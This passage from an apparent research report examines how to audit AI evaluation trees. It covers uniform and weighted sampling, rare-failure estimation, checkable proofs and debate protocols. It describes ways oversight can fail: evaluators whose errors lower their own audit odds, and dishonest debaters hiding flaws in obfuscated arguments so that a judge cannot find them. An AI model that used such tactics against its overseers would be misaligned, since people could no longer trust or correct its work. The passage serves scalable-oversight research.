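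Safety engineers face a similar problem. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, note that it is common to require the removal of every known fault, including any found in testing. After a fault is removed, the earlier test results apply to an older version of the program. In a tree, repairing the leaves changes the inputs to every level above, so the fresh sample has to include those levels even if their models have not changed.

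## Which errors do uniform random audits miss?

A fresh random sample is good evidence about how common errors are, but weak evidence about rare ones. If an error affects a share q of nodes, the clean-sample formula gives the probability that n uniform draws all miss it as (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, 300 audits have a 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, chance of missing an error that affects one node in 1,000.

| Nodes with the error | Chance that 300 audits miss it | Chance that 3,000 audits miss it |
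|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 97% |

Uniform random audits can miss rare errors, which matters most when those errors do a lot of damage. An audit that counts errors also treats them all alike, even though their costs can differ enormously. For example, a publisher's AI evaluators might work through a million nodes a year, making minor errors at 10,000 nodes that each cost $1 of an editor's time and overlooking libels at ten others that each cost the publisher $1 million. The error rate would be about 1%. A random sample of 300 nodes would typically contain three of the minor errors but have only a 0.3% chance of including any of the libels.

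On average, the slips cost one cent per node and the libels cost $10. An expert who adds up the cost of the faults in the sample will therefore nearly always underestimate the loss about a thousandfold. The estimate is unbiased only because the few samples that contain a libel overestimate the loss more than 300-fold.

A confidence bound doesn't help much either. After 299 clean audits, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. To bound the loss, the expert has to multiply that 1% by the most any node could cost, which here gives $10,000 per node, a thousand times the true loss. If the cost of one error is unlimited, so is the bound on the loss. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that this applies to every method based on sampling, because a failure too unlikely to detect could do unlimited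 harm.

### When only the average matters

Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care instead about the AI's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. A situation is not low-stakes if, for instance, an AI system could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

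In the formal version, an AI makes T decisions. The most that any one decision can cost, if the AI behaves well ever after, is ρ. The delay before the AI has learned from a decision is k, counted in decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want throughout, within a constant multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate, because √T grows more slowly than T. Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $1, the delay is 100 decisions and the AI makes a million decisions. The total loss is then at most $100,000, or ten cents per decision. If one decision can cost $1 million, the limit becomes $100 billion. Christiano's goal is therefore meaningful only if ρ × k, the damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it, is small compared with everything at stake. Researchers can prove that the standard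 training method reaches such a goal only for a mathematically simple class of problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

A short calculation shows why random audits are enough when stakes are low. Suppose the expert audits a random fraction x of decisions and recognises every error, and the developers can eliminate a type of error within k decisions of the first discovery. On average, the AI makes at most 1/x such errors up to and including the first one that the expert audits, and at most k more before the repair. The expected loss from that type of error is therefore at most:

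ρ × (1/x + k)

If the expert audits 1% of decisions, the delay is 10,000 decisions, and each error costs $1, the limit is $10,100 whether the error is common or rare. A rare error can go undetected for years, but it does little damage in that time.

Without the low-stakes assumption, the same audits may be useless. If each error costs $1 million, the limit rises to $10.1 billion. If the first error is irreversible, finding it later and retraining the AI won't undo the harm.

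Decisions that are each low-stakes can also add up to a bad outcome. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI could still do great harm there, because things could get worse through small steps that people don't understand. Random audits will include plenty of these steps, so they help if the expert can recognise each one as an error, which is doubtful if training has optimised the errors to look right.

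Small errors do the most harm when they are all in the same direction. Suppose 200 leaves each give a passage a mark between 0 and 1, and the root averages the marks. If every mark is off by 0.05 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and the root is typically off by 0.05/√200, or about 0.004. If every mark is 0.05 too high, the root is also 0.05 too high. An expert who accepts any mark within 0.1 of the right one would pass every leaf in both cases. The expert should therefore record the size and direction of each difference. Over 40 audits, the average difference would typically be less than 0.01 in the first case, but 0.05 in the second.

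### Drawing dollars instead of invoices

Accountants have long dealt with unequal stakes, since a false invoice for $1 million matters more than one for $10. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces their solution to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who began studying statistical sampling in the late 1950s. Stringer wanted a method that would still give a sensible limit when the sample contained no errors. The approach that grew out of this work, *monetary-unit sampling*, selects individual dollars:

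1. The auditor lists the items in an account and keeps a running total of their recorded values.
2. Dividing the final total by the planned number of audits gives a sampling interval.
3. Starting from a random dollar, the auditor selects one dollar per interval and examines the item it belongs to.
4. The auditor records the item's *taint*, which is its error as a share of its recorded value.

An item larger than the sampling interval is certain to be selected. Multiplying the average taint by the account's value gives an estimate of the total error. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* describes a hypothetical account with five items worth $2,000 in total, of which $280 is false. The auditor needs the error rate per dollar, which is 14%. Averaging the error rates of the five items gives 30%, mainly because the smallest item, worth $100, is entirely false.

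Drawing dollars may also turn up more errors. In 55 audits of money owed by customers, the median error rate was 2.4% per item and 4.0% per dollar, because larger items were more often wrong. (The researchers had chosen accounts with many errors, so typical rates are probably lower.)

Election auditors apply the same idea when they sample batches of ballots with probability proportional to the most error each batch could contain. The auditors in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) could have used much smaller error limits, and a smaller sample, if the election software had reported subtotals for smaller batches.

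In an evaluation tree, influence weights can take the place of dollars. Suppose a tree has 10,000 nodes, ten of which carry 3% of the total influence each, while the other 9,990 share the remaining 70% equally. If the expert audits 300 nodes chosen uniformly, each of the ten has a 3% chance of selection, so the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. If the expert instead makes 300 independent draws in proportion to influence, the chance of missing a particular one of the ten is 0.97³⁰⁰, or about one in 9,300. If the expert samples at 300 fixed intervals of cumulative influence, all ten are certain to be included, because each is nine times as large as the interval.

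The two samples also support different conclusions if every audit is clean. After 300 uniform draws, just under 1% of nodes could still be faulty, and these could include all ten important nodes and carry almost 31% of the influence. After 300 weighted draws, the faulty nodes carry at most 1% of the influence. About 90 of the weighted draws land on the same ten nodes, so the expert can lower this limit to 0.7% by auditing each of the ten once and using the other 290 draws on the remaining nodes.

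### Adding the AI's predictions

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines weighted sampling with the sequential tests used in election audits. In a *risk-limiting financial audit*, the auditor estimates what share of a company's recorded money is misstated, rather than testing a reported outcome as in an election audit. If transaction i makes up a share π(i) of the money and a fraction f(i) of its value is false, the misstated share is the sum of π(i) × f(i) over all transactions. The auditor tracks this sum with a confidence sequence and stops when the range is narrow enough.

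The range also has limits that don't depend on probability. The total misstatement is at least the amount found so far, and at most that amount plus the total value of the unchecked transactions.

Shekhar and colleagues show that an auditor would ideally draw transactions in proportion to π(i) × f(i), but that requires already knowing f(i). An AI system that has read the receipts can predict f(i) for each transaction, and if its predictions are accurate, the auditor can draw in proportion to π(i) times the prediction instead. This is risky unless the auditor knows how large the predictions' relative error can be, because the auditor will never draw a false transaction for which the AI predicts no misstatement.

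When the auditor doesn't know how accurate the predictions are, they can sample subtasks by value alone and use the predictions only to adjust the estimate. This adjustment works like the weighted correction for AI verdicts, with a weight based on the checks so far.

In simulations, the large transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Drawing by value gave narrower ranges than uniform sampling in all four settings, especially when few transactions were large. The target was a range five percentage points wide with 95% confidence. Without the non-probabilistic limits, uniform sampling had to check every transaction in all 500 trials to reach that target. Using predictions within 10% of the truth to guide the draws reduced the number of checks further. Using predictions only for adjustment also reduced checks, by a lot when the predictions correlated strongly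 with the truth and by little when they didn't. The simulations can't show how well an AI system would predict misstatements in a real company's books.

Shekhar and colleagues also consider an auditor who wants certainty and so has to check transactions from the largest down, until the rest are worth less than the tolerated error. In the tree of 10,000 nodes, reducing the unaudited influence to 5% this way takes about 9,290 audits. If 59 weighted draws find no faults, the expert can be 95% confident that faulty nodes have at most 5% of the influence.

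### When the weights are wrong

Monetary-unit sampling is more likely to draw items with larger recorded values, so it is good at catching a false asset recorded at $1 million but poor at catching a $1 million debt recorded as $10. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains that the method assumes every error is an overstatement no larger than the recorded value. Auditors also have to examine items recorded at zero separately, because the method can't select them.

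If a tree's influence weights come from the AI evaluators under audit, an error can reduce its own chance of being audited. Suppose a leaf model overlooks a murder and reports a quiet dinner. A system that ranks leaves by the importance of their summaries will then label this leaf as minor, which makes an audit less likely even if no model intended to deceive.

Weighted audits that find no errors still limit the true influence of faulty nodes if the expert knows how far declared influence can be from true influence. If no node's true influence is more than ten times its declared influence, the 1% limit from 300 clean draws becomes 10%. Without a known maximum ratio, the audits limit only the declared influence of the faulty nodes.

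The evaluators could declare upper limits instead of estimates. Fuller and colleagues prove a similar result for ballots. If the declared size of every batch is at least its true size, each ballot has at least a 1/M chance of being selected in each draw, where M is the declared total. If a tree's declared limits add up to three times the true total, a node with 3% of the influence has at least a 1% chance of being selected in each draw. The chance that 300 draws all miss it is at most 5%.

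A rubric's formula gives valid limits on how much each node can change the verdict, but for a free-text summary the only safe assumption may be that any node could change it completely. Every node then has the same limit, and weighted sampling becomes uniform sampling. Any unequal weights therefore involve some guesswork for a question like whether a plot is coherent.

The expert can guard against bad guesses by reserving some audits for uniform sampling. The table compares ways to allocate 300 audits across the tree of 10,000 nodes. The last column covers a decisive node that the system has labelled as having one hundredth the influence of an ordinary minor node.

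| Plan | 95% limit if every audit is clean | Chance of auditing the mislabelled node |
|---|---|---|
| 300 uniform draws | 1% of nodes are faulty | 3% |
| 300 weighted draws | faulty nodes have 1% of declared influence | 0.02% |
| top ten, then 290 weighted draws | faulty nodes have 0.7% of declared influence | 0.03% |
| top ten, 190 weighted draws and 100 uniform draws | faulty nodes have 1.1% of declared influence; separately, 3% of nodes are faulty | 1% |

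The reserve makes the mislabelled node far more likely to be audited than weighted draws alone, but the chance is still only 1%. Uniform draws are more useful for detecting a system that mislabels many nodes. If 3% of the labels are badly wrong, 100 uniform draws will include at least one of them 95% of the time. The expert should therefore check each node's declared influence as well as its answer. Finding a single hidden error requires either much more auditing or a different kind of evidence. (The theory of checkable proofs offers one alternative, which is to rewrite the work so that one error spreads to many places.)

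### Searching for failures

An expert can also deliberately look for the worst errors, for instance by writing test novels in which a lost sword reappears. AI developers call this red teaming. It can find failures that random sampling would almost never reach, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that an optimised search can find failures too rare to matter in practice. Such a search can also miss important failures by looking in the wrong place, so finding nothing doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate.

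Newer methods look for rare failures and also estimate how likely they are. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two approaches in small language models, and importance sampling was the more successful. This method samples from a distribution in which failures are more common, then gives each failure less weight to compensate. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the original counts as a thousandth of a failure.

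In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made a model less safe by changing its internal activity, then sampled from the altered version. This let them estimate harmful-answer rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many. They also found that a single test can be misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but after 10,000 tries per request, 74% had produced at least one. A small change in wording raised another model's estimated risk from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

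In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's weights instead, and test their method on events as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. That precision is impressive for so few samples, but the estimate can be far too low if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways that the original does, a problem Yang and colleagues call *under-coverage*. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) likewise report that estimators can collapse to zero or be systematically biased.

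Other methods approach a rare failure in stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to go wrong. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of increasingly severe thresholds. If there are four thresholds, and a tenth of the answers that reach each one pass it, the final event has a probability of one in 10,000. This method needs no access to the model's internals and can work with as few as 200 evaluations. But its probabilities refer to artificially generated prompts, so Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

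Jones and colleagues use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast the highest risk in a much larger set. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to cause a failure, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to as many as 1,000 times more prompts. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. An auditor who needs an upper limit that is too low at most 5% of the time can't use these forecasts as that limit.

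Sampling real usage avoids artificial prompts but can still miss rare errors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested unreleased OpenAI models on prompts from past conversations. They note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it. Even a much more common failure was hard to forecast. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

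These methods could help an editor choose between evaluators, but they can't certify a finished tree, because they estimate how often a model would fail over many runs, while the tree contains one recorded answer per node. They also need hundreds or thousands of outputs to be judged, usually by another AI, whose own errors then enter the estimate.

Li and colleagues provide an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure that testers haven't seen yet. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. If 300 audits turn up six kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next node has a new kind is about 2%. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with a betting test, which lets testers stop whenever the bound is low enough. The test works because the chance of a new kind of failure can only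 fall as testers see more kinds.

In a trial on records of coding agents with 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions, each with a reference label, to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When an AI did most of the labelling, the method needed only 896 reference labels but 8,943 sessions. As in other audits of AI verdicts, every true failure must have some minimum chance of a reference check.

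The bound covers the probability of new kinds of failure, but not how much harm they do. A publisher could use it to show that fewer than 1% of future nodes will contain an unfamiliar kind of fault. If the evaluators had never overlooked a libel during testing, an overlooked libel would count as unfamiliar, and ten of them in a million nodes would fit easily within that 1%.

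## What does the theory of checkable proofs say about spot-checks?

A decisive error that sits in one place is hard to find with random checks. In the early 1990s, computer scientists solved this problem for mathematical proofs by rewriting a proof so that any error shows up in many places. Their method doesn't work on expert judgements in ordinary language. Partly for that reason, AI safety researchers have studied letting an opponent choose which node to check.

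### Proofs that a few lookups can check

The result is the *PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem*. It covers the class of problems called NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. One such problem is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours share one. A colouring is easy to check, even though finding one may be very hard. Another is whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof shorter than a given length.

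Under the theorem, every such proof can be rewritten, at most polynomially longer, so that a checker can test it by reading a constant number of bits at random places. Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs* sets out two guarantees. Every true statement has a proof that the checker always accepts, and if a statement is false, the checker rejects any supposed proof of it with some fixed probability, however long the proof is. If that probability is one half, ten independent tests will all miss a false proof once in 1,024 attempts on average.

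In 1991 László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed how to encode a proof so that it can be checked by reading only a tiny part of it. Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues soon reduced that part to a constant number of bits. *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Radhakrishnan and Sudan, 2006) describes these first constructions as elementary but rather complex, and welcomes a much simpler one by Irit Dinur.

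Copying the proof many times would not achieve the same thing, because if one line in 224 is false, one line in 224 is still false after a hundred copies. Nobody can copy only the false line without knowing which it is. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) instead turns the problem into a list of small constraints and considers the smallest share of them that an attempted solution can violate. For a false statement with 224 constraints, that share may be as low as 1/224. An earlier version of the paper states the central lemma, which is that one round of rewriting doubles the share while multiplying the length by only a constant.

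Five doublings would raise the share from 1/224 to 32/224, or 14%. A checker who drew constraints at random would then need 20 draws instead of 670 for a 95% chance of finding a violation. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the doubling stops at a fixed ceiling that may be below 14%. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the proof's length, which keeps the total growth polynomial.

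### The linearity test

The simplest spot-check with a guarantee of this kind is the linearity test, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised around 1990 for testing programs. Take three facts about the prisoner's escape in the novel:

1. the prisoner gets away (true);
2. the guard takes a bribe (false);
3. the guard falls asleep (true).

The evaluator fills in a table with one entry for every group of facts, instead of listing three answers. The entry is 1 if an odd number of facts in the group are true and 0 otherwise.

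| Group of facts | Honest table | Table claiming the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

One false fact changes four of the eight entries. With 200 facts, one false fact would still change half the entries, because every fact belongs to exactly half the groups.

Changing fewer entries makes the table inconsistent, and the linearity test detects this. The checker picks two groups at random and forms a third from the facts that appear in exactly one of them. The entries for the first two groups should add up to the entry for the third, counting 1 + 1 as 0. In the honest table, "1 and 2" and "2 and 3" both have a 1, and the group they form, "1 and 3", correctly has a 0. Suppose somebody changes only the entry for fact 2, from 0 to 1. The entry for fact 3 is also 1,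 so the entry for "2 and 3" should be 0, but it is 1. Of the 64 possible pairs of groups, 18 (28%) expose the change, although only one of the eight entries is wrong.

If a table differs from every consistent table in at least a share δ of its entries, each test fails with a probability of at least δ. When δ is 10%, 29 tests, which take 87 lookups, have a 95% chance of exposing the inconsistency, even if the table has billions of entries. A table that passes may still contain a few wrong entries, so the checker can avoid reading any important entry directly. Instead, it looks up a random entry and a second entry, chosen so that the two entries' groups combine to give the group it needs, and adds the two values.

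Consistent tables can still be false, as the right-hand column shows, so a checkable proof must also satisfy equations that express the statement. For example, if the statement requires exactly one of facts 2 and 3 to be true, the entry for "2 and 3" must be 1. Suppose there are 224 equations and a false proof violates just one. The checker tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations whose coins land heads, and looks up the entry for the resulting group of facts. If the violated equation is included, the sum comes out wrong, so the checker has a one in two chance of detecting the error, compared with one in 224 if it checked a single random equation.

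Full proofs also need equations that multiply facts together, which require a second, larger table. Even the first table would have 2²⁰⁰ entries for 200 facts. The PCP theorem shows how to spread errors in a similar way using much shorter codes.

### Why expert verdicts don't spread

The coin-tossing step works because equations can be added together, so one lookup tests many at once. Expert verdicts on leaves can't be combined this way. The closest equivalent would be to ask the expert whether an odd number of leaves in a set of 112 are wrong, and the expert could answer only by auditing all 112.

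The encoding also needs a fixed statement and exact rules for what counts as a valid step. "The plot is coherent" is not a formula, and two good editors can disagree about whether a summary is faithful. An operator could still encode the log of an evaluation and use a few lookups to check whether its entries are consistent with each other, but not whether an expert would agree with any of them. Without the encoding, an error in one node of the tree stays confined to that node.

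Theorists model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that can consult an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, cite a more recent proof that no efficient interactive method with a single AI prover can verify every such computation, because some outcomes depend on every oracle answer being right.

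Chen and colleagues then prove that spot-checks do work in two special cases. In the first, the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. About 1/ε human judgements are then enough. In the cryptographic version of their method, the AI system:

1. commits to all the questions and answers by publishing a fingerprint of them;
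2. proves mathematically that those answers lead to the stated output;
3. reveals the answers at a few random positions, which a person checks.

The 1,000-question evaluation that split 60–40 fits this case, because at least 100 answers would have to be wrong to overturn it. Chen and colleagues' method needs about as many random checks here as the election-style audit did, but it removes the need to audit how the system combined the answers.

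They suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps with random slips, but their definition has to hold for the worst pattern of errors. If three people answer each of 224 questions and one question decides the outcome, two wrong answers out of 672 can change the outcome, which is a smaller share than one in 224. Repetition therefore fails here for the same reason that copying a proof does.

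In the second case, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and one query to it is enough. A fixed database can be encoded as such a polynomial. For example, a publisher's computer could encode a novel's text once, and an AI system could then prove how many passages mention the sword. Deciding whether the sword's return is a plot hole would still require judgement.

Encoding is therefore useful for the parts of an evaluation that are pure computation, such as combining the marks in a rubric tree. Short cryptographic proofs of computations are already widely used, and an operator could attach one to show that the root score follows from the logged marks. In principle, the operator could also prove that a particular model produced each answer, but not that the answer is right. In formal mathematics, a computer can usually check the whole proof, so there is no need to sample its lines.

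### Letting an opponent choose the node

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trained to win. The full case for an answer may be an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows only one path through it, and the two systems' arguments determine which one.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a system claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It also has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true counts are 97 and 75, so at least one of its two figures must be wrong, and the opponent points to a half with a wrong count. The system then has to split that half the same way. After ten rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

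In the book tree, the opponent would identify the wrong height-2 summary, then a wrong height-1 summary beneath it, then a wrong leaf. An expert who checked every node on this path would do four checks, whereas random sampling needs 213 checks for a 95% chance of finding one bad node. A tree with d levels needs about d checks, however many nodes it has. A book ten times as long would add roughly one level to the tree.

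The opponent can also name the faulty node directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses computations made of simple logical steps, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other names a step that is wrong. The judge reads the step's location, its disputed result and its two inputs, which take at most log₂(s) + 3 bits for a computation of size s. For a million steps, the judge would read at most 23 bits and check only one step. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited ability, so its bound covers the judge's time but not the difficulty of finding the error.

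A small experiment by Irving and colleagues compared chosen evidence with random evidence. An image classifier had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one honest and one dishonest, took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

An opponent can also expose errors that no audit of single nodes would catch. Irving and colleagues let debaters quote short extracts from material that is too long for the judge to read. An opponent that has read the whole novel can quote the passage where the sword sinks alongside the one where the hero draws it again, even though no node of the tree received both.

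All of this depends on the opponent finding the flaw. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they say whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. If both debaters are copies of the evaluator that misread the guard's nap as a bribe, both may miss the mistake.

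Current AI systems are imperfect opponents. Suppose an opponent found a single fault in a tree of 224 nodes 26% of the time, as the AI monitors did in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues. This is optimistic, since the physics solutions were shorter. Auditing the one node the opponent named would then be as likely to find the fault as auditing 58 random nodes. But when the opponent finds nothing, the editor learns little without knowing how often the opponent misses real faults. The expert still needs random audits to estimate the error rate.

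### Flaws that neither side can find

The most serious objection to debate came from experiments with human debaters. *Debate update* calls it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater makes an argument so long and complex that both sides know it must contain a flaw, but neither can find the flaw.

*Debate update* illustrates this with a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some value X and none above it. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so one of the two claims must be false. The honest debater can't say which one without learning something about the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Splitting each range further doesn't help. The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about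 an honest argument.

The researchers don't consider this example a threat, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They were more worried that debaters could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To do this, a debater defends an answer with a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

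Honest arguments were also long and fragile. The researchers mapped out two of them, and the debaters' biggest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that an argument can be trusted only if checking randomly chosen branches would find its flaws. The argument must be small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. So debate has the same limits as random auditing. An AI opponent can reread all 200 passages of a novel, so obfuscation is a minor danger for the book tree. The danger is greater for a large codebase or a long scientific argument, which may be too large for either system to search fully.

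### Writing out every step

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by requiring the first debater to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win with little more effort than the original reasoning took, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

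This works because the opponent can check each written step itself by predicting how a person would judge it, so its predictions must be accurate. The first debater must also be able to produce the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that an AI system may reach a conclusion by a short method of its own, while the argument people can follow is too long to write out.

People don't always give the same answer, so the paper has a second theorem for judgements that vary at random. Suppose a systematic review excludes a study for having a clear methodological flaw. The first debater predicts that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent disputes the prediction, the judge asks a sample of people, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

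The second theorem assumes that if the probability of each human answer changes by no more than some amount, the probability of the outcome changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². For a computation of T steps, K can be as large as T, but the method saves effort only when K is well below √T, which is about 15 for 224 steps. The theorem describes how the number of judgements grows and does not give a practical target. With K = 1, the protocol as printed has the judge collect roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step, though a version the researchers checked by computer uses different constants.

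Random variation in the judge's answers is also the easy case. The researchers leave open whether debate works when the judge is consistently wrong about certain questions.

### Estimating instead of finding

*Prover–estimator debate* keeps the short path through the tree but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the procedure:

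1. The prover answers the question and splits it into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw so that neither side can find it. It earns a reward when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and a bigger error earns a bigger reward. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw this way again at the next level, the error shrinks to one point.

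The researchers proved two guarantees. Against any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average and needs only moderately more computing power. An honest prover can also win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem incorrect. A version from July 2026 fixes this.)

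A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, by the union bound. A conclusion that rests on a majority can have a lower ρ. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A lower ρ means training needs fewer debates before it gets a useful signal. With ten subclaims at each of three levels, choosing branches at random takes about 10³ = 1,000 debates to catch one flaw. With a ρ of 4, the new protocol needs on the order of 4³ = 64.

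Wide splits require much more computation, because the estimator's computing time includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. A height-1 node combines ten leaf summaries, so the factor is about a billion, compared with 64 for a split into two. Splitting in two each time would keep the factor at 64, but 200 passages would then need eight levels instead of three.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists further open problems. The honest prover has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue, and the protocol leaves out the counterarguments that the original form of debate allowed. The guarantees also hold on average over many questions, so an editor can't treat the result of one debate as a verdict on one novel.

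An honest prover with only an unstable argument can lose even when its answer is right. The researchers consider this the safe way to fail, because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones. But it is a serious limitation for the editor, because a plot is coherent only if it has no contradictions anywhere. ρ is therefore as large as the number of subclaims, and the protocol does no better than choosing branches at random. An ordinary opponent is more useful here, since it only has to find two contradictory passages and show them to the expert.

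## What do audits of hard nodes cost?

An expert still has to judge the node, no matter who or what chose it. The sample sizes so far are numbers of audits, but a single audit can take from a few minutes to several days.

Wu and colleagues' labellers took about 13 hours to read and summarise a whole book, but only 10 to 15 minutes to write a summary or make three comparisons for a single task at any height in the tree.

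Professional work takes longer to judge than a passage of a novel. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from real occupations, had experts compare finished work without knowing who or what had produced it. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In Xie and colleagues' audit of rubric trees, the largest tasks also took over an hour each because the annotators had to check over 2,000 lines of scoring code as well as the rubric.

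AI research takes even longer to grade. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had AI agents replicate machine-learning papers and found that grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. They split each rubric until an expert who knew the paper could judge each leaf in under 15 minutes. The average rubric has 416 leaves, so at the full 15 minutes each, one attempt would take 104 hours. The rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 nodes, which makes it hard to budget for a random sample of attempts.

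The lowest figures come from experts who judge many things about the same document. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 scientific papers. The work took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism and nearly six hours per paper. Each paper had 36 criticisms on average, so the scientists could spread the time spent reading it over all of them.

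For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) brought about 30 referees together for two days to grade 39 AI-written solutions to research problems in mathematics. Two or three referees graded each solution. If the referees worked through both days and did no more work on the reports afterwards, a referee's report on one solution took between half and three quarters of a day.

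A computer can do most of the checking if the proof is in a formal language. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined ten machine-checked results that OpenAI had released and found that people needed to read only the formal statements, which were 0.26% of the code. But reading them required an expert, and OpenAI's records show that no human expert in the field had done it. Audit time therefore depends on difficulty as well as length.

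### Whole books or single steps

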